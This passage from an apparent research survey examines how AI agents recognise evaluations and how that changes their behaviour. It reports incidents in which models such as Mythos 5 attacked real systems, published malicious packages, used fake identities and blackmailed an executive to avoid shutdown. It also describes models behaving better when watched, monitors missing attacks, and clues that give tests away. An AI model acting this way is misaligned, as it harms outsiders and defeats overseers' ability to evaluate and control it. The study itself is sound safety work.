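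A search of this kind can show that a behaviour is possible but not how common it is. It also depends on somebody knowing what to look for. Slocum and colleagues wrote their descriptions after the incident, using OpenAI's account of it. They point out that standard tests did not cover most of these behaviours, and that some did not seem especially bad in isolation. For example, leaving a test file in a shared store looks trivial until another agent replies to it. They do not solve the problem of anticipating such combinations, but consider it an important question for future work.

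### Consequences that are hard to simulate

Anthropic expects simulation to become harder as models improve, and warns that their actions may eventually be "too sophisticated for our evaluations to realistically simulate". An auditor that writes tool replies has to guess how real software would respond to an attack. If the attack is new, the auditor may report success where the real software would have resisted, or hide a danger by reporting failure where the attack would have worked. A cyber range avoids this guesswork by running the real software, but only for the programs installed on it.

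Other people's reactions are even harder to simulate. A security company installed Mythos 5's malicious package from PyPI, and a simulated PyPI would have included that company only if the designers had thought of it.

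## Whether an agent can tell that it is being tested

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes recognising a test from saying so and from acting on it, because an agent can notice a test without mentioning it, or mention it without behaving differently. Researchers measure recognition by having the model sort transcripts of tests from those of real use, questioning it during a run, searching its reasoning for remarks about being tested, and reading its internal activity. These methods often give different results, partly because each misses something.

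### Sorting transcripts

The usual method is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test or from ordinary use (deployment). Needham and co-authors established this method in 2025, testing nine leading models on 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. They measured AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gives the best results as 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that the best model still did worse than a simple human baseline.

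Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 models, using 413 transcripts from more recent tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about every transcript, and the researchers picked the questions that produced its best performance. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model they tested from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did better than its predecessors.

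Sorting probably overstates how often an agent notices a test while it is working, because a model told to look for a test may spot one it would not otherwise have suspected. The method also assumes that the model answers honestly, which Li and colleagues say nobody has tested.

The model's answer also depends on how the question is worded. On two sets of tasks modelled on professional work, GPT-5.4 almost never answered "test" when asked about the motivation behind the task, but usually did when asked where the task came from. Both answers may be sensible, since a benchmark can consist of practical work.

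Models' different writing styles are another problem. Every model in the study tended to judge transcripts written by Claude models as real. Among real transcripts, authorship explained about 11% of the variation in scores, although it should have made no difference. A study that takes its tests from one company's model and its real sessions from another's may partly measure whether models can tell the two styles apart.

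A model that is good at telling tests from real sessions can still be wrong about most of the sessions it labels as tests, if tests are rare. Suppose it labels 80% of tests and 20% of real sessions as tests, and that one session in 100 is a test. Out of 10,000 sessions, it labels 80 tests correctly and 1,980 real sessions wrongly, so fewer than 4% of the sessions it labels as tests are tests.

### Questions during a run

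Researchers can find out how an agent understood its situation at a particular moment by cutting its transcript at that point, inserting a question and seeing how the model replies. Anthropic did this when it investigated the 2026 incidents and found that "What's going on?" often got a different answer from "Are you connected to the real internet?" A pointed question may also raise a doubt that the model didn't already have.

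A model's answer can depend on who the model thinks will read it. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its ordinary answers, and in 27% when told that the answer was a private note.

### Remarks that nobody asked for

Searching an agent's reasoning and messages for unprompted remarks about being tested avoids suggesting the idea to it. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) did this in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, using simulated scenarios in which a model worked as a research assistant at an AI company and had chances to sabotage safety research. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned before answering, and in 26.5% when it didn't. For an early version of Opus 4.5, the figures were 17.1% and 12.7%.

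These counts include passing thoughts about being tested. Models often raised the possibility, carried on with the task and later treated the situation as real. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers could not read its reasoning, so this is weak evidence that it didn't notice one.

Models remark on being tested much less often in many other tests. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), 11 of 15 models treated the task as a test in fewer than 5% of cases under every condition. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found very few such remarks, but the researchers could see only part of most models' reasoning.

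The testing tool can hide remarks as well. Petri's auditor can return to an earlier point and try again if the target becomes suspicious, so the final conversation may contain fewer remarks than the model made. Souly and colleagues therefore also counted remarks in the abandoned versions.

Frequent remarks by a model that it is being tested are a clearer warning, and some testers have discarded results because of them. Willison (2025) quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, the safety report that Anthropic published with the model. Anthropic withheld the full results of three families of extreme scenarios because the model had often said that they were tests. Anthropic expected that the model had also recognised them when it said nothing. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on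 a leading model for a similar reason.

### Reading a model's activations

A model's activations are the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Heidari and colleagues looked for a sign of recognition there in six open-weight models, whose internals anyone can inspect. They began with 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair said that the model was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. For each pair, they subtracted the evaluator activations from the real-user ones, and then averaged the differences:

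v = average of (a_real − a_evaluator)

The result, v, is a direction in the space of activations. A new prompt with activations a gets the score a · v / |v|, which measures how far its activations lie along that direction. A low score means the model processes the prompt more like the evaluator prompts.

The researchers scored each prompt at every layer of a model's processing. At the best layer, the scores separated benchmark questions from real users' messages with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to questions from an honesty benchmark showed no sign that it had recognised a test. A prompt's score also barely predicted whether the model would mention a test in its answer. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and for most models, scores based on a randomly chosen direction predicted these mentions about as well.

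So the models carry information that separates the two kinds of prompt, but that may not mean they recognise a test. Benchmark questions are tidier than messages from real users, and the scores may partly reflect that. In the two Olmo models, whose developers publish versions from each stage of training, the separation was present before any training as an assistant. Pushing the activations towards the evaluator side made models mention tests more often, so the direction does have some influence on what a model writes.

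### What gives a test away

Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small models to label prompts as tests or real use and explain why. Another model sorted the explanations by the kind of clue they were based on. In models with fewer than five billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), over 90% of the explanations concerned the prompt's format or artificial details such as invented names. In models with about 12 billion or more, around 60% did, and about 35% involved remembering a known benchmark or working out why someone would ask such a question.

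One method estimates how much each token in a prompt contributed to the model's label. In Phi-3 Mini, the most influential 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the effect, compared with about 45% in the larger Phi-3 Medium. The larger model seems to have relied more on the prompt as a whole. Rewriting a prompt to remove suspicious wording changed Phi-3 Mini's label in 59.5% of cases and Phi-3 Medium's in 48%.

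The trend is plausible, but it is based on only six models, all far smaller than those in the 2026 incidents. It is also based on the explanations the models gave when asked, which may not be the real reasons for their labels.

A task's surroundings can also make a model pay more attention to being tested. In Chaudhary (2026), *Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness*, models found a set of questions alongside a file explaining the consequences of their scores. One version of the file contained a warning that developers would remove some of a model's abilities if it scored above 50%. This plain warning barely affected GPT-4o-mini, which still got 97.8% of arithmetic questions right. After another model repeatedly rewrote the warning to make it more persuasive, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell to 4%.

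A model that ignores one mention of a test may therefore react strongly to another. The file announced the test openly, so the experiment doesn't show whether these models, which are now old, could detect a hidden test. Chaudhary's summary also highlights deliberate underperformance with no trace of awareness in the model's reasoning, but the detailed results contain only three such cases out of 2,419.

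### Simulated sessions that looked real

Souly and colleagues tried to remove the clues that come from an unconvincing environment. They started with real coding sessions in which UK AISI staff had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A model summarised the task in each session, and the researchers ran the same tasks in a simulation built on Petri. They studied the requests that Claude Code sends and copied its tools and way of working in the simulation.

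They then showed models a real session and a simulated one and asked which was the test. The best model was right only 62% of the time. Most scored below the 50% expected from guessing, which means they picked the real session as the test more often than the simulated one.

In the same simulation, models could still usually tell the sabotage scenarios from real sessions, often because the scenarios involved unusually sensitive, high-stakes work. Souly and colleagues call this task-driven awareness, as opposed to awareness caused by an unrealistic environment. They think it may be unavoidable, because people don't yet use AI in many dangerous situations.

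A model's suspicion that it is being tested might matter less than it seems. If the model would be just as suspicious of the same task in real use, its behaviour in the test is still a fair guide. But that is hard to check for situations that almost never occur in real use, which are often the ones testers most want to know about.

The near-chance result is also limited to 2025 models and ordinary coding tasks from one organisation. In later experiments by Ahlqvist and colleagues, newer models usually judged real sessions more realistic than Petri audits, even after extra work to make the audits realistic.

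### Figures for the newest models

The latest system cards report more awareness of testing. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models did, and its activations largely distinguish tests from real use.

Anthropic's investigators examined audit transcripts of Mythos 5.2 with tools that interpret activations, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the activations linked awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Mythos 5.2 may have noticed the test in more than 43% of transcripts, because a score of 6 also requires that this awareness influenced its choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), which reports these figures,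 criticises the system card for giving little or no indication of how awareness changed the model's behaviour.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a broader concept, metagaming, for reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model. The trade publication Forkast reports that Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples when the model reasoned at length. This figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 43% because the tests and methods differ.

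As models improve, their remarks about being tested may become a worse guide to whether they have noticed a test. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. If a future model mentions tests less often, it may be noticing fewer of them, or it may be noticing them without saying so. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) suggests studying the problem now, while it can still be studied directly in current models.

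### When a model takes the real internet for a copy

A model can also mistake a real system for a simulation. Anthropic's internal research model did so when it broke into a company's application. The model's target machine had shut down automatically after 24 hours, partway through the run, and the model reached the internet while looking for it.

The model then tested whether this internet was real, reasoning about the question for about 50,000 tokens. The security certificates matched genuine ones, which was strong evidence that it was real. But a well-known public storage site seemed to be missing, and some replies came back faster than the model thought possible. The model concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the entire internet.

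Anthropic later showed the same evidence, one piece at a time, to a fresh copy of the model, which classified 66% of the pieces as signs of the real internet. During the incident, the model had classified only 31% that way and 38% as signs of a simulation. When Anthropic replayed this part of the run, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time.

Some of this gap may not be bias, because the fresh copy didn't have the rest of the transcript, including the prompt's statement that there was no internet access. That statement gave the original model a reason to doubt that the internet was real. When Anthropic asked the model whether it had been biased, it at least partly agreed every time. But Anthropic had worded the question as an accusation that the model explained away evidence that the internet was real, so some of these admissions may only reflect a tendency to agree with criticism.

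The replays give better evidence that the model's pursuit of its task affected its judgement. When Anthropic showed the model only clear signs that the internet was real, the model left the real targets alone but always began looking for others that might be simulated.

### Training in simulations

Anthropic suggests that the way it trains models may contribute to this error. Many of its training environments imitate websites and applications, so a model is right to assume that they are simulated. It may then tend to assume the same whenever it is unsure.

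Anthropic examined the part of Mythos 5's training that rewards the model for completing tasks. In about one in 4,000 episodes, the model did something reckless, dishonest or destructive and said that this was acceptable in a simulation. Most of these episodes came from computer-use tasks, some of which had faults that made the intended solution impossible. The model made up data, guessed passwords and, in one case, paid with a colleague's card because "it's a sandbox anyway".

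These figures don't settle whether the model is biased toward assuming it is in a simulation, because they count only the bad actions it excused by calling its surroundings simulated. In the tasks where this excuse was most common, its rate fell from 0.65% to 0.14% during Mythos 5's training, so training doesn't seem to have rewarded it consistently. Opus 5 ended its training with a higher rate, 0.21%, but did much less harm than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's re-creation of the capture-the-flag incidents.

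Not every model in the incidents made this mistake. The early version of Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated, but it wrongly treated the outsiders' machines as part of the exercise, with a similar result.

Anthropic found no single cause for the biased reasoning. A direct test of its suggestion would compare models trained with more and less exposure to real systems. But that would mean letting partly trained models act on those systems, which sandboxes are supposed to prevent.

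### The parallel with malicious software

Security analysts faced a similar problem long before there were AI agents. They run suspicious programs in sandboxes to observe their behavior, and some malicious programs check for signs of a sandbox and behave harmlessly if they find any. Analysts have responded by making their sandboxes look more like ordinary computers. Businesses have also moved much of their work onto virtual machines, so a virtual machine is no longer a reliable sign that an analyst is watching.

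A malicious program can detect a sandbox only if somebody wrote a check for one into it, and an analyst who finds that check in the code has good evidence of bad intentions. But an agent can notice a test simply because it is good at drawing conclusions from what it reads, which is no evidence either way about whether it would misbehave elsewhere.

### Can realism keep pace?

There is some reason to think tests can be made hard to recognize. UK AISI's simulated coding sessions were hard to tell from real ones, and a judge model rated Lim and Neo's continuations of recorded sessions about as realistic as untouched sessions. Testers who start with real sessions and real software have much less to invent. Ordinary use is also becoming more like testing, because many working agents now run in sandboxes.

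Models keep getting better at spotting tests. OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), which adds that inconsistent tool replies and data can reveal a test. Singh and Chaudhary's results suggest that cleaning up a test's wording does less to disguise it once a model can reason about why the task exists.

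A simulation is much harder to keep consistent over a long run. Suppose each simulated reply has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a giveaway. The chance of at least one giveaway is about 3% over 30 replies and about 83% over 1,800. Opus 4.7 took roughly 1,800 actions before it found the real company it attacked.

Realism is therefore most likely to keep up with agents' ability to detect tests when the tests are short and involve ordinary work, and least likely to when they are long and involve rare and dangerous situations. Even perfect realism wouldn't guarantee that an agent believes its surroundings are real, since Anthropic's internal research model mistook the real internet for a copy.

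## How believing it is a test changes what an agent does

An agent's awareness of a test matters to testers only if it changes what the agent does. Believing that it is being evaluated tends to make a model behave better, but believing that its situation is simulated can lead it to do more harm, which can affect real people if the sandbox leaks.

### Behaving better under observation

In a 2025 study of agentic misalignment, Anthropic put models in charge of a fictional company's email. Each model learned from the messages that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. In one variant, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider before acting whether it was in a test or in real use. Claude blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those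 in which it said it was a test.

A gap this large could badly distort a test's results. If a model suspected a test in half its runs and the same rates applied, testers would see blackmail in about 31% of all runs, even though the model would blackmail in 55% of the runs it believed were real.

But Anthropic didn't control whether the model believed the situation was real. Opus 4 judged that in the same reasoning it used to decide what to do. Some runs may have contained details that made the scene look staged and blackmail look pointless. The model may also have called the situation a test because it had already decided not to blackmail anyone.

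UK AISI's investigation of its July incident found a similar pattern. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the attack on the open-source maintainer with several models, and Claude Opus 5.5 was the only one in their main comparison that never continued it. In its reasoning, it suspected more often than earlier Claude models did that it was in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model acts as its developers intend. Models with this suspicion generally did not attack. The prompt had told every model that it was in a hacking competition, so knowing about the exercise was not enough to stop the others.

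### Changing the evidence in front of the agent

Researchers can look for cause and effect by editing a transcript and having the model continue it many times with the edit and many times without it. Another model writes the replies to the agent's commands, and a grading model counts how often the agent takes the harmful step. The rest of the transcript stays the same, so any difference larger than chance comes from the edit.

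The earlier part of the transcript contains whatever the agent did wrong, and the model may carry on in the same way. Resampling is therefore better for comparing two versions of a situation than for estimating how often an agent would misbehave from a fresh start.

Anthropic resampled the run in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI. It restarted the model at two points, once while the model was still exploring what it could reach and once just before it committed to the upload. Anthropic added signs that the internet was either real or fake, such as genuine or forged certificate details, and let the model continue for five turns.

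At the second point, adding evidence of a real internet made Mythos 5 more likely to say its target might be real, from about 11% of runs to 88%. But it went ahead in about 45% of runs whether it was given evidence of a real internet, evidence of a fake one, or neither. In one continuation it noted that the site looked like the real one, or a very complete simulation, and added "proceeding regardless".

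Anthropic then inserted a line into a command's output stating that the machine was live on the public internet and not a replica. After that, Mythos 5 never continued the upload by its original route. In 22% of runs, it looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead. So the model did change its behavior when told that the internet was real, but only when the statement was unambiguous.

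### When permission matters more than realism

Anthropic also resampled a run in which Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. This time, the model reacted to quite different evidence.

| What Anthropic added to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Went further, for example by changing data or trying to bypass a login | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
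| Nothing | 48% | 21% | 69% |
| A registration record showing an established business | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 21% | 2% | 23% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The registration record made no meaningful difference because Opus 4.7 already accepted that the company was real. When Anthropic stopped the run and asked, it answered 89% of the time that the company was real. But 75% of the time it also answered that it was authorised to access the system, usually reasoning that the company had some arrangement with the organisers of the exercise.

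When Anthropic asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it did not. Without that prompting, it questioned the company's ownership or its own permission in only 1.5% of replays. A more realistic simulation would not have fixed this, because the model had correctly judged what was real.

### Stopping and giving up

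Anthropic's internal research model had stopped its attack when it recognised a real company's name. Anthropic replayed that moment many times, letting the model take up to ten actions in each replay, and it stopped in only 5.5% of them. It stopped in none of the replays where the researchers replaced the name with a fictional one, and in all of those where they began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real.

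The original outcome may therefore have been lucky. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have had an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent. An agent that has ignored one good reason to stop may be likely to ignore the next.

Giving the same model an early way to quit worked much better than clues about what was real. Anthropic changed the instructions to say that the model could end the task without penalty if its environment had failed. The model then quit in every replay within four turns of finding that its target machine had shut down. When the replays started from a later point, where the model was already debating whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns in only 40% of them.

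### Sixteen corrections and a ban

UK AISI's incident allowed a more demanding test. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so during a long task it periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary, which is called compaction. Järviniemi and colleagues edited the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to the maintainer's project. They then let the model continue from the edited summary for up to 50 turns, while a simulator without internet access supplied the results of the model's commands.

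The original summary described real people as "personas", so the researchers first replaced such words with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications, including that the account was older than the exercise, that its apparent link to the exercise was a coincidence of wording, that the attack would affect real people, that the maintainers were not authorised targets, and that the attack would not lead to the flag. The researchers ran 25 samples at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16.

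Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 samples with the full set of clarifications. Järviniemi and colleagues counted preparing for an attack as continuing it, so the model did not necessarily submit malicious code every time. The result still suggests that the model would continue the attack at least 89% of the time under these conditions.

The researchers then added a section telling the model not to attack and to undo what it had already done to the maintainers. This worked in most samples, but Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25. With so few samples, the true rate could be between about 3% and 31%.

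This ban appeared in the model's summary of its own work, not in the user's instructions, so ignoring it is not quite the same as disobeying an operator. The same summary still listed the attack among the next steps, and the model could not follow both. But a cautious agent with contradictory notes about attacking a stranger would have stopped, and Mythos 5 did not stop in those three samples.

The position of a warning may matter as much as its wording. In Anthropic's resampling of the PyPI run, a user message reminding Mythos 5 to touch only the systems named in its task stopped it 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before the harmful step. The rate fell to 55% with one turn of the model's own work in between, and to 40% with three. Position may partly explain why one plain statement stopped the PyPI upload when UK AISI's 16 clarifications failed. The statement appeared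 in the newest output, whereas the clarifications were scattered through a long summary.

### Answers that don't match actions

Järviniemi and colleagues also asked Mythos 5 directly about the maintainer, using the same edited summaries. After about four clarifications, it said more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would cause harm. With more clarifications, its answers became more accurate, but it kept attacking at the same rate.

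Three other Claude models (Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) and two OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. The result depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

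A question can make a model consider something it would have ignored while working. In the replays, models reasoned about possible harm in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may carry over well to direct questions but less well to long, difficult tasks. They could not test this without detailed information about the training.

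Testers can't rely on an interview to predict what an agent will do. An agent that gives the right answer about a stranger's safety may still attack the stranger a few turns later. Even models that stopped attacking typically didn't undo their earlier actions against the maintainer.

### An honest mistake or a convenient one

Shortly after its incident, UK AISI did not yet know "when the agent understood it was taking real world action", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). If Mythos 5 had sincerely mistaken people for characters in an exercise, more convincing evidence should have corrected the mistake. The alternative is motivated reasoning, in which a model reaches a conclusion because that conclusion lets it continue, rather than because the evidence supports it.

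There is a reasonable case that Mythos 5 made an honest mistake in the PyPI run. The prompt told it that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Many of its training tasks were simulations, so the assumption had often been correct before. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated, and Anthropic found no evidence that it was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. It also abandoned its original route when it read that the internet was unmistakably real.

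The resampling results are hard to reconcile with this explanation. If Mythos 5 had attacked because it thought nothing was real, weakening that view should have reduced the attacks. In both investigations, edits made Mythos 5 much more likely to say that its targets might be real, or that it might harm someone, but it attacked about as often as before.

Mythos 5 was also biased towards interpreting the evidence as part of a simulation. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each command's output from the PyPI run in isolation, and the copies labelled 79% of the outputs as signs of real systems. During the run itself, the model clearly labelled about 1% that way, described 72% as part of the simulation, and did not address the question for the rest.

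This comparison is somewhat unfair to the original run, since a model working through a long task has no reason to assess every reply separately. It also had the prompt's false statement in front of it. But UK AISI found faulty arguments even after correcting much of the misleading information. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. These were among those that Mythos 5 used:

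| Argument that the maintainer was simulated | Share of Mythos 5's answers | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The project contains a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant | 90% | Human programmers use such assistants too |
| The maintainer's profile invites contributions | 49% | Many real projects do |
| The exercise must have a solution | 34% | This assumes that attacking the maintainer is the solution |
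| A real exercise would never authorise an attack on an outsider | 17% | Nobody had authorised it |
| The date is 2026 | 12% | It was 2026 |

Every invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. On its own, this is only limited evidence, because the maintainer was real, and a model arguing that the maintainer was real had plenty of good evidence and little need for bad arguments. The comparison between models is more persuasive. Mythos 5 used more invalid arguments than any other model tested, including less capable Claude models, so a general lack of ability doesn't explain them.

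The timing also suggests motivated reasoning. In the PyPI run, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to about 88% of its answers shortly after it committed to its plan. The share then fell almost to zero and was still there when the model published the package. After the second compaction it jumped back to about 40%, although nothing about the internet had changed. The model's accumulated reasoning therefore seems to have affected its answers more than any new evidence did.

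UK AISI saw a similar drift in its replays. As the attack went on, Mythos 5 said more often that the maintainer was simulated, even with all 16 clarifications in its notes. UK AISI had another model check whether the commands' results justified this claim. The results were evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of 25 runs, neutral in six, and evidence for a link in only one.

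Pressing Mythos 5 about the risk rarely made it more cautious. In cases where the model had admitted some chance of real harm, often as a hedge such as 10%, Anthropic asked it why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, the model withdrew the admission and said that everything was certainly simulated. In 7%, it stopped or reduced the scope of its actions.

Together, these findings are better evidence for motivated reasoning than for an honest mistake. They don't mean that Mythos 5 secretly held the opposite view. Readings of its activations gave only weak hints of unstated doubts, and people also talk themselves into convenient conclusions without planning to lie. Both investigations found a model pursuing its assigned task, and Järviniemi and colleagues think the bias probably came from a drive to complete it. They are cautious about this because much of their evidence is the model's own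 statements.

In October, Anthropic published its own assessment of the UK incident, for which it closely studied the run in which Mythos 5 attacked the maintainer and examined the other eight runs in which the model acted against outsiders. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the model's use of fake identities to pressure the maintainer "a severe form of dishonesty". That description is fair if the model had good reason to think that the maintainer was a real person, though inventing a person to deceive a character in a game would hardly deserve it.

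Motivated reasoning can also mislead monitors that read an agent's chain of thought, as it did in the PyPI run. The monitor that missed this incident flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. The monitor flagged about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed it only the user's messages, the commands and their results. A monitor may do better if it also judges the actions without the agent's explanation.

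### A hundred simulated attacks

To find out whether the July attack was a one-off, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. Each exercise named a permitted target and began with a summary of earlier failed attempts. They measured how often a model turned to an outsider, such as an open-source maintainer, and tried to deliver malicious code. This kind of attack, called a supply-chain attack, reaches a target by tampering with software it uses.

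| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for stopping short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
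| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, apparently for different reasons. Opus 5.5 did not develop any attacks on outsiders. GPT-5.5 sometimes did, and when it went no further it mostly cited obstacles, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might have gone ahead. Opus 4.8's rate might be higher in longer tests, since it reached the limit on how much text it could process in 153 of its 200 runs.

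In its reasoning, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation, a test of its conduct, in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked afterwards, it said this was at least part of the purpose 45% of the time. Most models more often described the internet services they reached as real than as simulated.

A simulator wrote the results of the models' commands. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that these results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the other models. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the July incident, where they needed to know how a model responds to evidence that a person is real. They kept it in the 100 exercises but warn that it might behave differently on the real internet.

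UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it to the public. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model carried out forbidden attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. Its 32% attack rate could overstate the danger if it attacked because it regarded everything as fake. But the attacks were still outside the task's limits, and the model had reasoned about possible real-world harm in 99% of the runs in which it attacked, compared with 40% for Mythos 5.

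### Why newer Claude models attack less

Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 attacked far less often than Mythos 5 in UK AISI's exercises. They may have learned to respect limits, or become better at recognising when they are being tested on this. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes Anthropic and UK AISI as disagreeing about which explanation is right.

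In UK AISI's tests, the newer Claude models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect an alignment evaluation, both in their reasoning and when asked, so Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they can't confidently attribute the fall in attacks to better alignment. They also don't claim that awareness caused the fall. They compared a few models that differ in many ways, and did not change one model's awareness to see whether its attacks increased.

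Anthropic's explanation is better training, and it has some experimental evidence for this. Before releasing Mythos 5, it trained a version on a few early tasks designed to teach appropriate limits. In some tasks of this type, a legitimate obstacle makes success impossible, and the model earns a reward only by accepting failure. Anthropic was unsure of the early tasks' quality and worried that they made the model lazy, so it released a version trained without them, which it now considers a mistake.

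It later returned to a partly trained copy of Mythos 5 and continued training it with a broader set of these tasks. A grading model scored the results from 1 (best) to 10 in 12 simulated scenarios designed to provoke biased reasoning. The copy with the extra tasks averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5 and 5.2 for the partly trained copy both started from. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged below 2.

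These scores improved across recent models before Anthropic began tracking biased reasoning closely, so it had not simply trained the models to pass this evaluation. But the scenarios were simulated audits, and the scores don't show whether a model recognised them as tests. A model repeatedly rewarded in training for giving up on impossible tasks may have learned to respect obstacles, and it may also have learned that an impossible task is probably a test of its conduct.

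Replaying the real incidents is a partial check, because most of the text in the transcripts came from real systems rather than a simulator. Anthropic restarted several models just before the harmful steps and recorded whether they went ahead on the next turn. In the PyPI run, Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time, Mythos 5.1 about 85%, and Opus 5 every time. In the internal research model's run, Mythos 5.1 held back about 75% of the time, but Opus 5 almost never did.

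These results are encouraging for Mythos 5.1 and mixed for Opus 5. Mythos 5.1 was also more willing than any other model tested to say that the systems in these two runs were real, which is consistent with improved judgement. But the test lasted only one turn, and the models were continuing another model's work. They may also have suspected a test, since the original task was a hacking exercise.

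The newer models did much worse in Anthropic's own simulated capture-the-flag task, where Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 caused severe harm in about a third of runs. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because Anthropic counted more kinds of harm and its auditor tried to provoke them. The models may also have understood the situations differently. In Anthropic's task they did severe harm only after calling their surroundings simulated, whereas in UK AISI's exercises they often suspected that their own conduct was being tested.

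Researchers could separate the explanations by comparing runs of the same model that differ only in whether it suspects it is in an alignment evaluation. If Mythos 5.1 still refused to attack when it did not suspect this, better training would be the more likely reason. Järviniemi and colleagues are working on more realistic simulations to compare models more directly.

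## What a test result says about behaviour outside the test

A test shows how an agent responds to the test's inputs. Its behaviour may change in real use, where the inputs are different. That change has an exact mathematical limit, which depends on how well the best possible observer could tell the two kinds of input apart.

### How far behaviour can change

Suppose that an agent is fixed, meaning that it works the same way in tests and in real use. Its observations are everything it receives before it acts, such as the prompt, web pages and the results of its commands. For any group A of possible observations, let P(A) be the probability that an observation from a test belongs to the group, and Q(A) the same probability for real use. The total variation distance, d, is the largest gap between the two that any group produces:

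d = max over A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

If tests look exactly like real use, d is 0. If they have no observations in common, d is 1.

After each observation x, the agent takes a harmful action with some probability h(x). Its harmful rate is the average of h(x) over test observations in tests, and over real observations in real use. Because h(x) lies between 0 and 1, these two rates can differ by at most d, the total variation distance between the test and real distributions of observations. They differ by the full amount if the agent always acts harmfully after observations that are more common in real use than in tests, and never after any others.

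The distance d also determines how well anyone can recognise a test. Imagine a classifier that sees one observation, equally likely to come from a test or from real use, and answers "test" whenever the observation belongs to group A. Its accuracy is

½P(A) + ½(1 − Q(A)) = ½ + ½(P(A) − Q(A))

With the best choice of A, the last bracket equals d, so the best possible accuracy is (1 + d)/2.

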